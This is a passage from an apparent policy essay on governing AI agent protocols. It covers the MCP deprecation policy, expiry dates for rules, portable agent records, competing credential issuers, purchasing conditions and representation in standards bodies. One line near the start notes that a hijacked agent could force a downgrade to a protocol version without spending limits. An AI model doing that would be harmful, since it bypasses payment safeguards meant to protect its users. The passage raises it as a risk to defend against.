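If both sides still support old versions, an attacker may push them towards the oldest one. In 2014, Google researchers showed that an attacker could make browsers fall back to a flawed encryption method from 1996 and then read data it was supposed to protect. A hijacked agent could similarly claim to support only a version without spending limits. The hotel could prevent this by accepting old versions for searches but not for payments. Supporting old versions also takes work. Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, reports that large companies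 using MCP called indefinite support "corrosive tech debt".

His policy gives deprecated features a form of expiry date. MCP's maintainers must now wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as deprecated and removing it, or 90 days if it creates an active security risk. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets releases for the last Tuesday of March and September, so a feature deprecated in July 2026 could be removed no earlier than 28 September 2027. Before this policy, the maintainers dropped one feature without warning three months after adding it, and left an older connection method deprecated with no end date.

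The maintainers can still keep a deprecated feature for as long as they like, so the date gives developers time to prepare but doesn't guarantee removal. Expiry dates in law don't guarantee removal either. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, then extended them briefly and made 14 permanent in March 2006. An expiry date does force someone to argue for renewal, which is useful if there is new evidence. A rule on agents should also specify what happens if it lapses. If a rule requiring approval for large payments expired, those payments would no longer need approval by default.

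### Portable records and competing issuers

A traveller may stay with a bad company if they can't move their agent's permissions and records to another one. American mobile customers had a similar problem until 2003, because changing company meant losing their number. An agent's portable file could include spending limits, blocked sellers and past disputes, with signatures that a new company can check.

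Portability creates a risk of theft. Criminals have persuaded phone companies to transfer victims' numbers and then received the security codes for their bank accounts. If an agent's history were portable too, false complaints would follow it to the new company, a lasting record would help companies track its user, and good behaviour under one model may not predict good behaviour under the next. Moving the user's limits and receipts is therefore easier to justify than moving a general reputation score.

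If several organisations can issue agent credentials, no single one can exclude a developer. Website certificates work this way. Let's Encrypt could enter the market with free certificates because browsers accept many issuers. But a website's security then depends on the weakest issuer. In 2011, a hacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on users in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and it went bankrupt. They could act quickly because, even with competition among issuers, they still decided which ones to trust. Public logs of every certificate now make false ones easier to spot, though a public log of personal agents would need to hide who uses them.

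### Purchasing conditions and seats at the table

Government purchasing can create a market for a safer design without banning the alternatives. In 1993, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard for saving electricity, and manufacturers soon built many of their ordinary models to meet it.

Purchasing rules can also favor the wrong design. From 1990, a NIST standard required US agencies to ask for OSI products when they bought network equipment. Many kept using TCP/IP, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. The Energy Star rule specified a result, low power use, while the OSI rule specified a particular technology. An agency buying AI agents could also specify results, requiring that access end within five minutes of revocation, that records name both the agent and its principal, and that the agency can export its data when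 it changes supplier. Vendors could meet these conditions with any protocol. But someone has to test whether they do, and a small supplier may struggle to pay for the tests.

People affected by agents could also have seats on the bodies that make the rules. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, tried this in 2000 by letting internet users around the world elect five of its directors. It abandoned public elections two years later, amid concerns about low participation and organised campaigns to capture seats. Groups representing users now choose one of its 16 voting directors, who can raise objections but is easily outvoted.

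Open participation also has a newer problem, which is that agents can take part. W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records that a group working on digital credentials banned non-human agents from its mailing list so that every message would come from an identifiable person. At the same meeting, the company Vouched presented a framework for agent identity that it had donated to shared bodies. A company can pay staff to attend such meetings for years, but the gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list probably doesn't know the meetings exist.

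Standards bodies could pay consumer and disability groups to attend, as the EU does for consumer representatives in European standards work. They could also require authors to consider people who never attend. The IETF already requires a section on security in every standard it publishes. A similar section for agent protocols could explain how a person with no account would learn that an agent had affected them, and how they could object. Authors might fill it with boilerplate, so reviewers would need the power to send the draft back.
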